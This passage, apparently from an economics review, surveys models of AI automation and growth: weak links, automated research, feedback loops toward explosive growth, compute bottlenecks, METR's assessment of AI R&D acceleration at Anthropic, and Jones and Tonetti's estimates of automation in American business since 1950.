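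The formula also depends on the tasks' share of total cost, which can be very different from their share of all tasks. In the earlier example, machines did half the tasks but accounted for only 20 percent of income, so unlimited machines raised output by 25 percent. When σ is 1 or higher, there are no weak links, and infinite productivity in a single task would make total output infinite. Jones and Tonetti see this as a reason to assume σ is below 1.

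### Three long-run cases

In the long run, growth depends on what happens to the last human tasks. Jones and Tonetti compare three possibilities.

If machines eventually become cheaper than people at *every* task, the economy becomes the self-reproducing economy described in the previous section, and growth accelerates for as long as machines keep improving. This happens even though σ is below one, because no slow-improving human task remains to hold output back.

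If people must always do some of the work, such as teaching kindergarten or caring for patients with dementia, growth eventually slows to the rate at which people get better at those tasks. These permanent weak links rule out endless acceleration, but output could still grow very fast for decades first. Suppose that labour receives 60 percent of income today, that machines take over nine tenths of the tasks people now do, and that everyone moves into the remaining tenth. With unlimited machines for everything else, the task formula gives a ceiling of about 33 times today's output for σ = 0.3 and 167 times for σ = 0.5. An economy that reached the lower ceiling in 30 years would have grown by more than 12 percent a year on average.

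In the third case, the human share of tasks shrinks towards zero but never reaches it. The steady growth path of Aghion and colleagues is one example, but Jones and Tonetti constructed others in which growth explodes. Which outcome occurs depends on how quickly the remaining tasks are automated and how quickly machines improve.

It may be hard to tell which case applies until late in the process. In Jones and Tonetti's simulation based on past automation in American business, the three paths are indistinguishable for 75 years.

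### Would σ stay the same?

σ is a fixed number in the models, but in practice it partly reflects how firms organise their work. If a manager has to approve every document and writing gets faster, documents soon pile up awaiting approval. The firm could remove this weak link without automating approval if it changed its rules so that most documents didn't need it.

Such changes can take decades, as they did when factories reorganised around electric motors. The economic historian Paul David, cited in Rinehart's (2026) testimony to the United States Senate, called that move a "long-delayed and far from automatic business". This suggests that σ may be low in the first years of a new technology and higher later, as it appears to be for energy. If reorganisation raised σ from 0.3 to 0.75, the immediate gain from infinitely productive cognitive work would rise from 19 percent to about 240 percent.

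When firms automate more tasks, capital replaces labour more easily than σ alone would suggest, but in the task model this is a rise in β rather than a change in σ. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) disagrees with Jones about how much weak links will constrain the economy and expects growth of at least 30 percent by 2040. Its main reason is that automation will happen sooner, so much of this disagreement is about β and could persist even if both sides agreed on σ.

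The history of computers is evidence against a large rise in σ. If firms had learned to substitute cheap computing for most other things, computers would have earned a growing share of income as they got cheaper. Jones and Tonetti report that computers' share of income in American business rose to 4.3 percent in the late 1990s but has since fallen to 3 percent, even though firms have had decades to reorganise around them. The comparison with AI is imperfect because people still had to tell those computers what to do, and AI may take over some of that work.

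Firms also have no control over the part of σ that comes from what people want. Benzell notes in the Unjournal review that σ can be read as a description of tastes. A hospital can reorganise to cut its nurses' paperwork, but patients who want a nurse at the bedside will not accept cheaper software instead.

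## Automating the research that produces new ideas

In the models so far, the stock of ideas, A, is either constant or grows at an assumed rate. But AI could also automate some or all of research. The effect on growth then depends on how research input turns into new ideas.

### Why ideas drive long-run growth

Economists call ideas nonrival because any number of people can use the same idea at once. A tractor can plough only one field at a time, but once someone has invented a method of crop rotation, every farmer can use it. The economist Paul Romer built a theory of growth on this property in 1990. Doubling K and L is enough to double output because the second Earth described earlier could copy our inventions. In the Cobb-Douglas formula with α at one third, doubling A as well multiplies output by about 3.2.

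The idea production function gives the flow of new ideas:

dA/dt = c·R^λ·A^φ

R is research input, such as the number of researchers, and c is a constant. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers produce twice as many ideas. If λ is lower they produce less than that, for instance because they duplicate each other's work. The exponent φ describes how existing ideas affect the search for new ones. It is positive if old ideas help researchers find new ones and negative if the easy discoveries run out. Dividing by A gives the growth rate:

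growth of A = c·R^λ / A^(1−φ)

Romer set φ and λ to 1, so A drops out of the right-hand side and growth is proportional to the number of researchers. Doubling the number of researchers would double the growth rate permanently. In 1995 Charles Jones objected that the number of researchers had risen greatly while growth had not, and he changed the model by letting φ be less than one. The denominator then rises as ideas accumulate, so a constant number of researchers produces slower and slower growth. Growth is steady only if the numerator and denominator grow at the same rate, which requires

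growth of A = λ/(1−φ) · (growth of R)

In semi-endogenous growth models, research produces new ideas, but the long-run growth rate of ideas depends on how fast research input grows. If people do the research, that rate ultimately depends on population growth.

### How much harder ideas are to find

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Bloom, Jones and colleagues divided the growth rate by the effective number of researchers, which they estimated from research spending and the wages of skilled workers. They call this ratio research productivity, and Romer's model implies that it is constant. They found that it had fallen sharply in every industry, product and group of firms they examined. For the American economy as a whole, with λ set to 1, they estimated 1 − φ at about 3.1. This means that whenever A rises by 1 percent, research input must rise by about 3.1 percent to keep A growing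 at the same rate.

If research input grows by 4 percent a year, A grows by 4/3.1, or about 1.3 percent a year. If research input stopped growing, A's growth rate would halve within 25 years and fall to about 0.4 percent after 50.

The best-known example in "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" is Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a computer chip. Each doubling now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Yet the difficulty of finding new ideas about chips has risen unusually little for the amount of progress made. Twenty doublings multiply chip density by about a million, which is far more than the 18-fold rise in research input. These two figures imply that 1 − φ is only about 0.2 for chips.

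Setting λ to 1 is a convention. Trammell and Korinek point out that such data can be used to estimate the ratio λ/(1−φ), which is about one third for the whole economy, but not λ and 1−φ separately.

### A one-off jump in research input

Suppose that AI multiplies research input once, and research input then goes back to growing by 4 percent a year. Growth in A jumps at first. Ideas then accumulate faster, so new ones also get harder to find faster, and growth drifts back to 1.3 percent. A ends up permanently above its old path, by a factor equal to the one-time multiple in research input raised to the power λ/(1−φ).

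| Jump in research input | Growth of A at first | After 10 years | After 50 years | Final level of A (old path = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.3% | 1.3% | 1.3% | 1 |
| Twofold | 2.6% | 1.9% | 1.4% | 1.25 |
| Tenfold | 13% | 3.3% | 1.5% | 2.1 |
| Hundredfold | 129% | 3.8% | 1.5% | 4.4 |

The table uses λ = 1. If λ were 0.5 and the ratio λ/(1−φ) stayed the same, the final levels would not change, but the economy would approach them more slowly. A tenfold jump would then initially raise growth to about 4 percent instead of 13.

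Research contributes little to the 2030 scenarios of Korinek and colleagues because ideas accumulate slowly. In their extreme scenario, GDP in 2030 is 32 percent higher than without AI, and research spending, a share of GDP, rises with it. That would eventually raise the stock of ideas by 10 percent, but by 2030 the gain is only 0.6 percent. They think this is probably a lower bound, because research in their model doesn't speed up automation.

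Research input could rise by much more than 32 percent. Trammell and Korinek estimate that, with software as capable and efficient as the human brain, the Nvidia chips in use in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers in the world. This computing capacity has doubled about every ten months for six years. At that pace, six more doublings would take five years and give 640 million virtual researchers. If they all worked as well as people and did only research, total research input would be 65 times today's, and A would eventually be almost four times as high as on its old path. Living standards would rise enormously, but growth would still return to its old rate.

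The same reasoning applies if AI takes over only some research tasks. Aghion and colleagues apply the task model to research, with σ below one, so the tasks left to people limit research output. As in production, if AI takes over half of the tasks and σ is 0.5, the effect is eventually the same as quadrupling the number of researchers. With 1 − φ at 3.1, A ends up 56 percent higher. The long-run growth rate would rise only if φ were 1, as in Romer's model.

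### When research input grows with ideas

AI has a lasting effect on growth if it keeps raising research input. Aghion and colleagues consider a case where AI takes over a constant fraction θ of the remaining human research tasks every year. As in production, people concentrate on fewer and fewer tasks, and with λ = 1 the long-run growth of A is

[θ/(1−σ) + growth in the number of researchers] / (1−φ)

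If θ is 1 percent, σ and φ are both 0.5, and the number of researchers is constant, A grows by 4 percent a year. But the formula holds only if capital grows faster than the effective research workforce, and the measured value of φ makes this condition hard to meet. When 1 − φ is 3.1, the formula gives growth of only 0.65 percent for A. Capital would grow no faster than that, while the effective research workforce would grow by 2 percent. Machines would eventually become the scarce input, and research could expand only as fast as the economy built more of them.

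The supply of machines also sets the pace if they do *all* the research. Suppose that people still make the goods, so that output is A·L with a constant workforce, and that a constant share of output pays for research machines. When A doubles, output doubles, and eventually so does the number of research machines. R is then proportional to A, and putting this into the idea production function gives

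growth of A ∝ A^λ / A^(1−φ) = A^(λ+φ−1)

If λ + φ is above one, each new idea speeds up the search for the next, and A reaches infinity in finite time. If the sum is exactly one, growth is steady. If the sum is below one, growth fades, because ideas get harder to find faster than the economy can add research machines. Aghion and colleagues set λ to 1, so they get a singularity whenever φ is above zero.

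The condition for runaway growth is equivalent to λ/(1−φ) being above one, so we can test it without knowing λ and φ separately. The measured ratio is about one third, and Trammell and Korinek conclude that automating research alone would not sustain even steady growth with a constant population.

That ratio describes human researchers. Ekerdt and Wu, cited by Trammell and Korinek, argue that researchers' average ability declined as a larger share of the population went into research. AI research could avoid this decline by using many copies of the most capable model. Correcting for the decline raises the ratio to about three fifths, still below one. The ratio in chip research is about five. The table shows how much the ratio matters when A initially grows by 2 percent a year, λ is 1 and the workforce is constant.

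| Value of 1 − φ | First doubling of A | Second doubling | Third doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.1 (whole economy) | 78 years | 336 years | 1,438 years |
| 1.67 (corrected for researcher ability) | 44 years | 70 years | 111 years |
| 1 (the threshold) | 35 years | 35 years | 35 years |
| 0.2 (computer chips) | 27 years | 15 years | 9 years |

The figure for chips assumes that progress came entirely from research in that industry. Chip makers surely also benefited to some extent from discoveries elsewhere, which would make the true ratio lower. Better chips also do not raise output in every other industry by the same proportion.

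If the workforce grows, automated research does raise long-run growth in this model, but only modestly. Research input now grows at the growth rate of A plus the growth rate of L, and solving for steady growth gives

growth of A = λ/(1−φ−λ) · (growth of L)

If the workforce grows by 1 percent a year, automation raises the long-run growth of A from 0.32 to 0.48 percent a year. Both rates are below today's, which depends on research input growing faster than the population.

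The condition is easier to meet when several feedback loops act together, for instance if machines also replace workers in production, or if AI research improves the AI that does the research.

### Bottlenecks within research

Unless machines replace researchers entirely, they may speed up research only slightly. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, Benjamin Jones (2025) calculates how much faster a laboratory with a fixed budget would make progress if machines became better at research tasks or took over more of them. His main examples assume that the elasticity of substitution between research tasks (σ) is 0.5 and that machines and other non-labour inputs account for one third of research spending.

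Suppose first that machines became infinitely productive at everything they already do in research. A laboratory could then spend its whole budget on the remaining human tasks, 50 percent more than before. It would also no longer have to wait for the machines' part of the work. Each effect speeds up research by a factor of 1.5, so together they speed it up by a factor of 2.25. However, much of the non-labour spending goes on accelerators, telescopes and buildings, which better AI does not replace. If AI can do only half of the non-labour tasks, infinite productivity at those tasks speeds up research by a factor of only 1.44.

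AI helps much more if it also takes over tasks that people do now. If people keep a fraction h of their research tasks, and machines are infinitely productive at all the others, the speed-up is

[1/(h·(1−s))]^(1/(1−σ))

where s is the machines' share of spending before the change. The last column of the table uses the economy-wide estimate of 1 − φ to convert each speed-up into an eventual level of A.

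| Human research tasks taken over by AI | Maximum speed-up | Final level of A (old path = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.25 | 1.3 |
| 25% | 4 | 1.6 |
| 50% | 9 | 2.0 |
| 90% | 225 | 5.7 |

AI has to take over slightly more than half of human research tasks to speed up research tenfold, however intelligent it is. If AI took over 80 percent, machines about ten times as productive as today's would be enough. Benjamin Jones applies this result to the "country of geniuses in a datacenter" imagined by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. If more than half of human research tasks require work outside a computer, even millions of such geniuses could not speed up research tenfold.

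His value for σ comes partly from an earlier study with Mohammad Ahmadpoor, which covered hundreds of scientific and technical fields and found a median of about 0.5. That study relied on differences among people on research teams, and machines may combine with people differently. Past research tools give more direct evidence of bottlenecks. Telescopes and microscopes improved on human eyesight almost without limit, and the AI system AlphaFold made it vastly easier to predict the shapes of proteins, but none of these tools sped up its whole field in proportion.

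The share of tasks that AI can take over varies by field. In pure mathematics and software design, nearly all the work is thinking, so very capable AI could speed up research enormously. In drug development and particle physics, experiments take up much of the time, which would limit the speedup. These slower fields can in turn be weak links in the economy, a problem Benjamin Jones calls a "double bottleneck".

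Benjamin Jones calculates that if productivity growth rose permanently from 1.8 to 2.6 percent a year, living standards would multiply about 50-fold in 150 years. That increase in growth is far smaller than a tenfold speed-up, but sustaining it would require research input to keep rising. If 1 − φ is 3.1, a single 44 percent speed-up in research would raise growth to 2.6 percent at first, but would eventually leave A only about 12 percent higher than it would otherwise have been.

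### Would AI do research differently?

The estimates of λ and φ come from research by people, who have separate brains and communicate slowly. With AI, extra computing power can go into a larger, well-integrated system instead of more separate researchers. Trammell and Korinek suggest that this could raise λ, because larger research efforts would waste less work. AI would need a λ about three times as high as people's to meet the condition for runaway growth through λ alone. If people's λ is already close to 1, AI would need a λ of about 3, which means that doubling research input would produce about eight times as many ideas. If people's λ is below about 0.3, AI could meet the condition with a λ no higher than 1.

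AI might also change φ. Many inventions combine existing ideas, and a person can consider only a few combinations at once. People also have more to learn before they reach the frontier of a field, which Benjamin Jones has called the burden of knowledge. AI that could absorb far more of what is known would reduce both problems. It could not help if good ideas are running out, because, as Aghion and colleagues argue, better researchers would not change which ideas are there to be found.

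Some research also has to happen in sequence, because each experiment depends on the result of the last. Trammell and Korinek describe models in which this limit is so strong that growth approaches a maximum rate however many researchers there are. In these models, extra researchers add less and less to growth even if ideas don't get harder to find, which would also explain why growth stayed steady as the number of researchers rose. Automating research would then bring growth closer to the maximum, but growth could exceed it only if better technology also sped up the sequential steps. Research may also need information that only ordinary economic activity produces, such as how a new machine performs in daily use. In that case, even a vast number of virtual researchers would eventually have to wait for the economy to grow.

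Speeding up research can also weaken the incentive to do it. A company profits from an invention only until a rival improves on it, so if AI helps rivals innovate faster, the company's profits end sooner. Aghion and colleagues give an example in which machines do the first stage of each innovation and people do the second. Speeding up the first stage shortens the period of profit so much that people do less of the second stage, and growth can fall.

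*Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026) studies how automating research affects the kind of research that firms choose. In the model, AI makes it easier to combine ideas from distant fields, which is riskier but leads to larger advances. Under some conditions, firms at first respond to automation by attempting more of these combinations. Beyond a certain level of automation, they switch to safer, smaller improvements because rivals would replace a major invention too quickly.

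The evidence so far on whether AI broadens or narrows research is mixed. In a study of papers from 1980 to 2025, cited by Bazzichi and colleagues, Hao and colleagues found that scientists who adopted AI published about three times as many papers as those who did not, while the range of topics narrowed by nearly 5 percent. More productive scientists may have been quicker to adopt AI, so AI may not explain the whole difference in output. By contrast, Hill and Stein found that basic research on proteins with previously unknown structures increased after the release of AlphaFold2.

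## Feedback loops and the condition for explosive growth

Automated research leads to runaway growth only if each new idea speeds up research enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding the next one. Data for the economy as a whole suggest that new ideas do not speed it up enough. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models research in several sectors at once, where ideas from one sector make research in others more productive and higher output pays for more research in every sector. Feedback loops that are each too weak to keep growth accelerating may then be strong enough together.

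AI links research sectors unusually closely because AI systems that do research are software running on chips. Improving either the software or the chips increases research output in every field that uses these systems, even if the other stays the same.

### Two research sectors

Let A₁ be the efficiency of AI software and A₂ the performance of a computer chip. With a fixed number of chips, the amount of research AI can do is proportional to P = A₁·A₂. Suppose AI does all of the software research but only a share x of the chip research, and the elasticity of substitution σ between AI and people in chip research is one. Research input is then proportional to P in software and to P^x in chips.

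In the previous section, steady growth required A to grow at λ/(1−φ) times the growth rate of research input. This ratio is the return to research, written here as r (earlier, r was the return on capital). If a sector has a return of 2, its technology doubles twice whenever cumulative research input doubles.

Now suppose that P grows at some rate G. Research input grows at G in software and at x·G in chips, so software improves at the rate r₁·G and chips at r₂·x·G. P is the product of the two technologies, so its own growth rate is the sum:

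growth of P = (r₁ + x·r₂)·G

If the bracket equals one, the loop returns exactly the growth that went into it, and growth is steady. If the bracket is below one, growth fades. Growth explodes if

r₁ + x·r₂ > 1

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) lists an estimate of 0.83 for r₁, based on computer chess. At that value, software research alone would not sustain explosive growth. The return to chip research is about 5 if all progress in chips came from research in that industry. With these two numbers, the condition for explosive growth holds once AI does about 3.4 percent of chip research. If the return to chip research were only 1, AI would have to do 17 percent.

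With several sectors, the condition depends on a table. Each entry gives the percentage by which the flow of new ideas in one sector rises when the stock of ideas in the same sector or another rises by 1 percent. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that growth explodes if the table's dominant eigenvalue is above one. Roughly, if all the stocks rise together in the right proportions, the flows of new ideas rise by a larger percentage than the stocks did. With a single sector, the table has one entry and the condition is λ + φ > 1, as in the previous section.

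### The loop through output

So far the number of chips has been constant. If the economy spends a constant share of its output on chips, their number eventually grows as fast as output. Let y be the percentage by which output rises when P rises by 1 percent. The condition becomes

r₁ + x·r₂ + y > 1

At first, y is about equal to the share of the economy's costs that goes to work done by AI. The loop through output would add 0.02 if that work were only today's software, which accounts for 2 percent of costs, and 0.33 if AI did all cognitive work, which accounts for a third. With a software return of 0.6, a chip return of 5 and 5 percent of chip research automated, the first two terms add up to 0.85. Adding 0.33 for the loop through output would raise the total to 1.18, even though each of the three loops is below one on its own.

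Weak links work against this. When the elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ, is below one, automated tasks make up a smaller share of costs as AI gets cheaper, so y falls unless AI keeps automating new tasks.

The loop can also start inside a single company before it visibly affects GDP. Cunningham and colleagues note that Y can stand for an AI company's revenue, which grows as its models improve and pays for more chips and data. One company can expand this way without raising chip prices much, but the whole industry can't. The industry has to wait for new chip factories and power plants, so this loop is slower than the one through software.

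### What drives the six-year result

Davidson and colleagues simulated their network model with numbers based on trends in AI progress. Full automation of software research, together with 5 percent automation in the other sectors, produced a singularity within six years.

The two-sector example helps explain which inputs matter for such a result. The table shows the number of years until the equations reach infinity. It assumes that λ is 1, the return to chip research is 5 and the number of chips is constant. It also assumes that software efficiency initially grows 2.5-fold a year and chip performance 35 percent a year, and that better chips replace old ones immediately.

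| Return to software research | No chip research automated | 5% automated | 25% automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.83 | never | 45 | 5 |
| 1.2 | 3.7 | 3.6 | 2.8 |

When the software return is below one, automating 5 percent of chip research turns fading growth into explosive growth, but only after 45 years. The same automation hardly matters if the software return is 1.2. In this example, 5 percent automation outside software therefore produces a singularity within six years only if software research has a high return or the loop through output is strong. The initial growth rates matter just as much, since doubling them for both technologies would halve every time in the table. Every time would double if λ were 0.5 and the returns stayed the same.

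The example also sets σ to one, which assumes that the tasks people still do never limit how much AI can speed up chip research. At σ = 0.5, infinitely productive AI that could do only 5 percent of the tasks would give chip research a one-time speedup of about 11 percent, even if the people it replaced all moved to the other tasks. After that, the loop through chips would add nothing more unless AI took over more tasks as it improved. Davidson and colleagues similarly found, when they added bottlenecks to their model, that growth still explodes if the automation of tasks advances fast enough.

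### Software that improves itself

In a narrower set of models, the numbers of chips and people stay constant, so an explosion can come only from AI improving its own software. Without the other loops, the condition for an explosion is r₁ > 1.

Davidson and Houlden's *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* (2025) puts this return at 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. If software efficiency starts out growing 2.5-fold a year and λ is 1, then with a return of 0.4 its growth rate halves within nine months, while with a return of 3.6 efficiency reaches infinity in about 18 months.

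Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, give rough odds for three loops, leaving aside any human decision to slow down. They estimate that fully automated software research has about a 50 percent chance of sustaining acceleration by itself. Adding automated chip design raises the chance to about 75 percent, and adding robots that build chips and chip factories raises it to about 90 percent. They add up the returns of the separate loops, as in the formula above with x equal to one. The odds are judgements, and they note that the three returns are probably correlated, since all the loops are weak if extra intelligence helps research little.

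### Efficiency and capability

Using a single software return means counting many mediocre AI researchers as equivalent to a few excellent ones. Tadepalli considers this implausible and separates two kinds of progress. Efficiency is how much work AI gets out of a chip on tasks it can already do, and capability is the share of research tasks it can do at all. With σ below one, an explosion needs both to improve quickly. If only efficiency improves, the tasks people still have to do hold back research. If only capability improves, the same chips are spread over more tasks, and the number of virtual researchers doesn't grow.

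Each kind of progress has its own return, and the lower of the two decides the outcome:

efficiency return = (growth of efficiency)/(growth of R)

capability return = (rate at which the human share of tasks shrinks)/[(1−σ)·(growth of R)]

Tadepalli estimates that efficiency grows about 2.5-fold a year and research staff about 2.4-fold. In continuous growth rates, these are 0.92 and 0.86, so the efficiency return, which is their ratio, is 1.07, barely above the threshold of one. The capability return is 3.45. When Tadepalli drew the inputs at random from ranges that reflect the published evidence, both returns were above one in 49 percent of draws. Tadepalli does not treat this figure as the probability of explosive growth.

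The capability estimate is the more doubtful of the two, even though it is further from the threshold. It relies on time horizons measured by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do the tasks that the model completes half of the time. Tadepalli uses a period in which time horizons doubled every 131 days, and assumes that research work is spread across task lengths in the same way as METR's 96 test tasks. Under that assumption, AI takes over 60 percent of the remaining human work with each doubling, and the human share of research would shrink by about 92 percent a year with software and computing power both improving. Real research projects are longer and less well specified than test tasks, so a large part of the work may stay with people for much longer. Under Tadepalli's most cautious assumption about task lengths, with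 everything else unchanged, the capability return is still 1.4.

Uncertainty about efficiency matters more for the result, because that return is so close to one. Estimates of efficiency growth in Tadepalli's sources range from about 9 percent a year, counting only improvements that work equally well for small and large models, to 3.2-fold a year. Cunningham and colleagues cite a more recent estimate of tenfold a year for all software progress. With research staff growing as before, the return would be 0.1 if efficiency grew 9 percent a year and 2.7 if it grew tenfold.

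The calculation also treats people as the only research input, although laboratories had far more computing power for experiments each year. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that salaries make up about a third of the cost of developing models and that the supply of AI chips grows 3.3-fold a year. If the other two thirds of research input grew at that rate, the efficiency return would fall from 1.07 to 0.85, below the threshold.

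### Whether computing power limits AI research

AI researchers also need chips to test their ideas. If experiments and thinking are complements, a laboratory with a constant number of chips soon gains little from more virtual researchers. Suppose researchers account for a third of a laboratory's costs and computing for experiments accounts for the rest. If the elasticity of substitution between them (σ) is 0.5, an unlimited number of researchers would speed up research by only 50 percent.

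Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, derive the condition for a software explosion in each case:

- If σ is above one, the condition is λ + φ > 1, the same as without any limit on experiments.
- If σ is one, λ counts only in proportion to the researchers' share of costs. With a share of one third, the return to research would have to be above 3.
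- If σ is below one, φ itself must be above one.

In the last case, a constant number of human researchers could have caused explosive growth without AI, which is hard to reconcile with the evidence that ideas get harder to find.

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages in those years, and they measured how strongly the laboratories shifted towards it. Their first estimate of σ was 2.58, which makes computing and researchers close substitutes. When they allowed for the possibility that useful experiments must get larger as the leading models do, the estimate fell to −0.10. In theory σ can't be negative, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would make experiments and researchers almost perfect complements.

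Whitfill and Wu lacked data on research computing for most years, so they assumed it was one third of the computing used for training. This is a particular problem for the second estimate, because training computing is then both an explanatory variable in the regression and part of what the regression explains, leaving only the number of employees to explain. Both estimates would also be biased if the true ratio changed over time, though not if it were constant at some other value. It may have changed. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used about nine times as much computing for experiments as for final training runs in 2024.

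The estimates do not settle the question. The companies could help answer it by testing how much research slows down when they cut their researchers' computing budgets.

AI could also get around the limit by choosing better experiments, or by learning more from small ones. But if it does this for only some parts of the work, the gain may be temporary, which Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt. Suppose training a model has two stages that each use half the computing, and AI improves only the second. Even if the second stage needed no computing at all, the whole process would be only twice as efficient.

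### Faster progress in 2026

Cunningham and colleagues also tried to measure the current strength of the software loop, while people still do much of the research. Their measure is how much the productivity of AI research rises when models gain one point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. Growth would sustain its own acceleration if each point raised research productivity by at least 15 percent. Their rough estimate for the period since coding agents appeared is 9 percent, about 0.6 of that threshold, and they think the figure has been rising.

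A loop of that strength can still speed up progress a great deal, because the numbers of chips and researchers keep growing. Each percentage point of growth from outside the loop adds another 0.6 points through better AI, those add another 0.36, and so on, for a total of 2.5 points. If the loop stayed at 0.6, progress would eventually settle at 2.5 times its old pace without exploding.

This affects how to read METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which staff spent 11 weeks studying the company's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR estimated Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and attributed roughly 80 percent of the acceleration to AI. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute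 did not explain the acceleration. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and is 1.4 when models from other companies are included. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning.

A doubling is strong evidence that the feedback loop exists, but it does not show that the loop has passed the threshold. A loop with half the required strength would eventually double the pace of progress, and a loop above the threshold would also pass through a doubling. After that, the pace levels off in the first case and keeps increasing in the second. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. About a year of faster growth is not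 enough to tell whether the acceleration compounds. But METR looked for bottlenecks that would stop further acceleration over the next year and found no obvious ones, which is some evidence that the loop is above the threshold.

Figures for individual tasks can make the loop look stronger than it is. Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. From this, Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, infers that coding agents have more than doubled what an Anthropic researcher gets done, assuming that a line of code is worth as much as before. Colleagues at METR disagree with the analysis. Even if it is right, research as a whole speeds up by less when experiments are a bottleneck.

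Anthropic's results do not show how GDP would change. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from broad ones, which raise output across the economy. The software loop needs only narrow capabilities, so AI that is excellent at tasks with checkable answers could speed up its own development for some time while its effect on most other work grew slowly.

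### Why the equations reach infinity

If the software return is 1.2, software efficiency initially grows 2.5-fold a year, and the number and quality of chips stay constant, a singularity occurs after 6.5 years. Software efficiency reaches 64 times its starting level halfway through, a million times after 90 percent of the time, and a trillion times 24 days before the end.

The equations allow this because they assume that the return to research stays at 1.2 forever. In practice it would fall. A program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast, and other kinds of software must have limits too, even if nobody knows where they are. The time needed for training and testing also becomes a constraint. The model assumes that a new generation of AI contributes to research as soon as someone discovers the improvement behind it, even near the end, when efficiency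 doubles within hours.

An infinite value therefore means that the equations stop describing the economy some time before that date, though the earlier part of the path may still be accurate. If software could improve a million-fold before reaching its limits, the path above could be accurate for nearly six years, and the model would fail only in the last eight months. If the limit were a tenfold improvement, the model would fail after about two years. The six-year result of Davidson and colleagues is also best read as an estimate of when growth would become so fast that something outside the model had to slow it.

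World population once followed such a path. According to Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, it took 1,100 years to double from about 200 million, and the next four doublings took 660, 140, 60 and 40 years. A curve fitted to those doublings would reach infinity in the twenty-first century. But growth began to slow in the second half of the twentieth century, long before the planet ran out of room, mainly because families chose to have fewer children.

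## Projecting forward from seventy years of past automation

Whether growth explodes depends on how fast machines take over tasks and how fast the machines improve. The models described so far mostly assume both rates. Jones and Tonetti estimated them from American data going back to 1950, then used the estimates to simulate the rest of this century and beyond. They have revised the work several times, and unless noted otherwise, the figures below come from their March 2026 draft, which they call preliminary.

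### Separating better machines from better workers

The accounting uses the task model with σ = 0.3. Either people or machines do each task, and both can get better at it over time. Growth in total factor productivity (TFP) then has two parts:

TFP growth = baseline + (capital's share of income)·(machines' lead)

The machines' lead is how much faster machines improve than people at given tasks, in percentage points a year. The baseline is people's own improvement plus everything else that raises TFP, such as better products. The lead is multiplied by capital's share because machines do only part of the work.

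In the private business sector, TFP grew by 1.2 percent a year between 1950 and 2023, and capital's share of income averaged 35 percent. Jones and Tonetti use output per worker and the labour share to calculate the effective productivity of labour, which grew by 2.3 percent a year. Part of that growth came from automation, which let the same workers concentrate on fewer tasks. If firms automate a fraction x of the remaining human tasks each year, this effect adds x/(1−σ) to annual growth, or 2.4 points when x is 1.7 percent. Subtracting it leaves a baseline of about −0.1 percent a year, so machines must have improved about 3.6 points a year faster than people to produce the TFP growth in the data.

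A baseline near zero means that people have hardly improved at individual tasks, unless something else was holding productivity back. This is more plausible given that official TFP figures already exclude the gains from better education. Jones and Tonetti suggest comparing a college graduate today with one from 1950 at inverting matrices or writing essays without a computer. Today's graduate would probably not be much better.

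For this calculation, Jones and Tonetti also assume that newly automated tasks used at least as much labour, on average, as the other human tasks. Every task is essential in this model, so the tasks that people are slow at take up the most labour. Machines are often well suited to these tasks, a pattern known as Moravec's paradox. Chess and difficult mathematics are hard for people but were relatively easy to automate, while walking and seeing are the reverse.

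Under this assumption, the machines' lead is at least 3.6 points. If each automated task freed more workers than average, concentration explains more of labour's productivity growth, so the baseline is lower and the lead is larger. If firms mostly automated tasks that took little labour, the lead could be smaller than 3.6 points. Jones and Tonetti leave testing the assumption to future work.

### Asking a language model what machines did in 1957

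Official statistics do not record which tasks machines perform. Jones and Tonetti considered hiring research assistants to search the literature on each industry, but instead used Deep Research, an OpenAI tool in which a language model searches for sources and writes a report. They first asked it to list 100 to 150 tasks in each sector that were essential both in 1950 and today, and that people could in principle do. For car making, their examples included engine assembly and windshield installation. They then asked what fraction of each task was automated in 1957, 1967 and so on, and averaged the answers with equal weights.

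The estimated automated share of tasks in private business as a whole was 33 percent in 1950, 55 percent in 1975, 72 percent in 2000 and 81 percent in 2023. The human share fell from 67 to 19 percent, or by about 1.7 percent a year. The table gives the results by sector. Its last column shows the share of TFP growth that each sector would have lost if firms had automated no more tasks after the starting year.

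| Sector | Starting year | Remaining human tasks automated per year | TFP growth per year | Machines' lead (points per year, at least) | TFP growth lost without further automation (at least) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private business | 1950 | 1.7% | 1.2% | 3.6 | 87% |
| Agriculture | 1950 | 2.0% | 3.3% | 3.2 | 28% |
| Computers | 1987 | 4.2% | 12.8% | 9.5 | 20% |
| Motor vehicles | 1987 | 2.4% | 1.7% | 5.5 | 57% |
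| Retail trade | 1987 | 1.6% | 1.7% | 8.5 | 50% |
| Software | 1987 | 3.2% | 1.8% | 3.8 | 50% |

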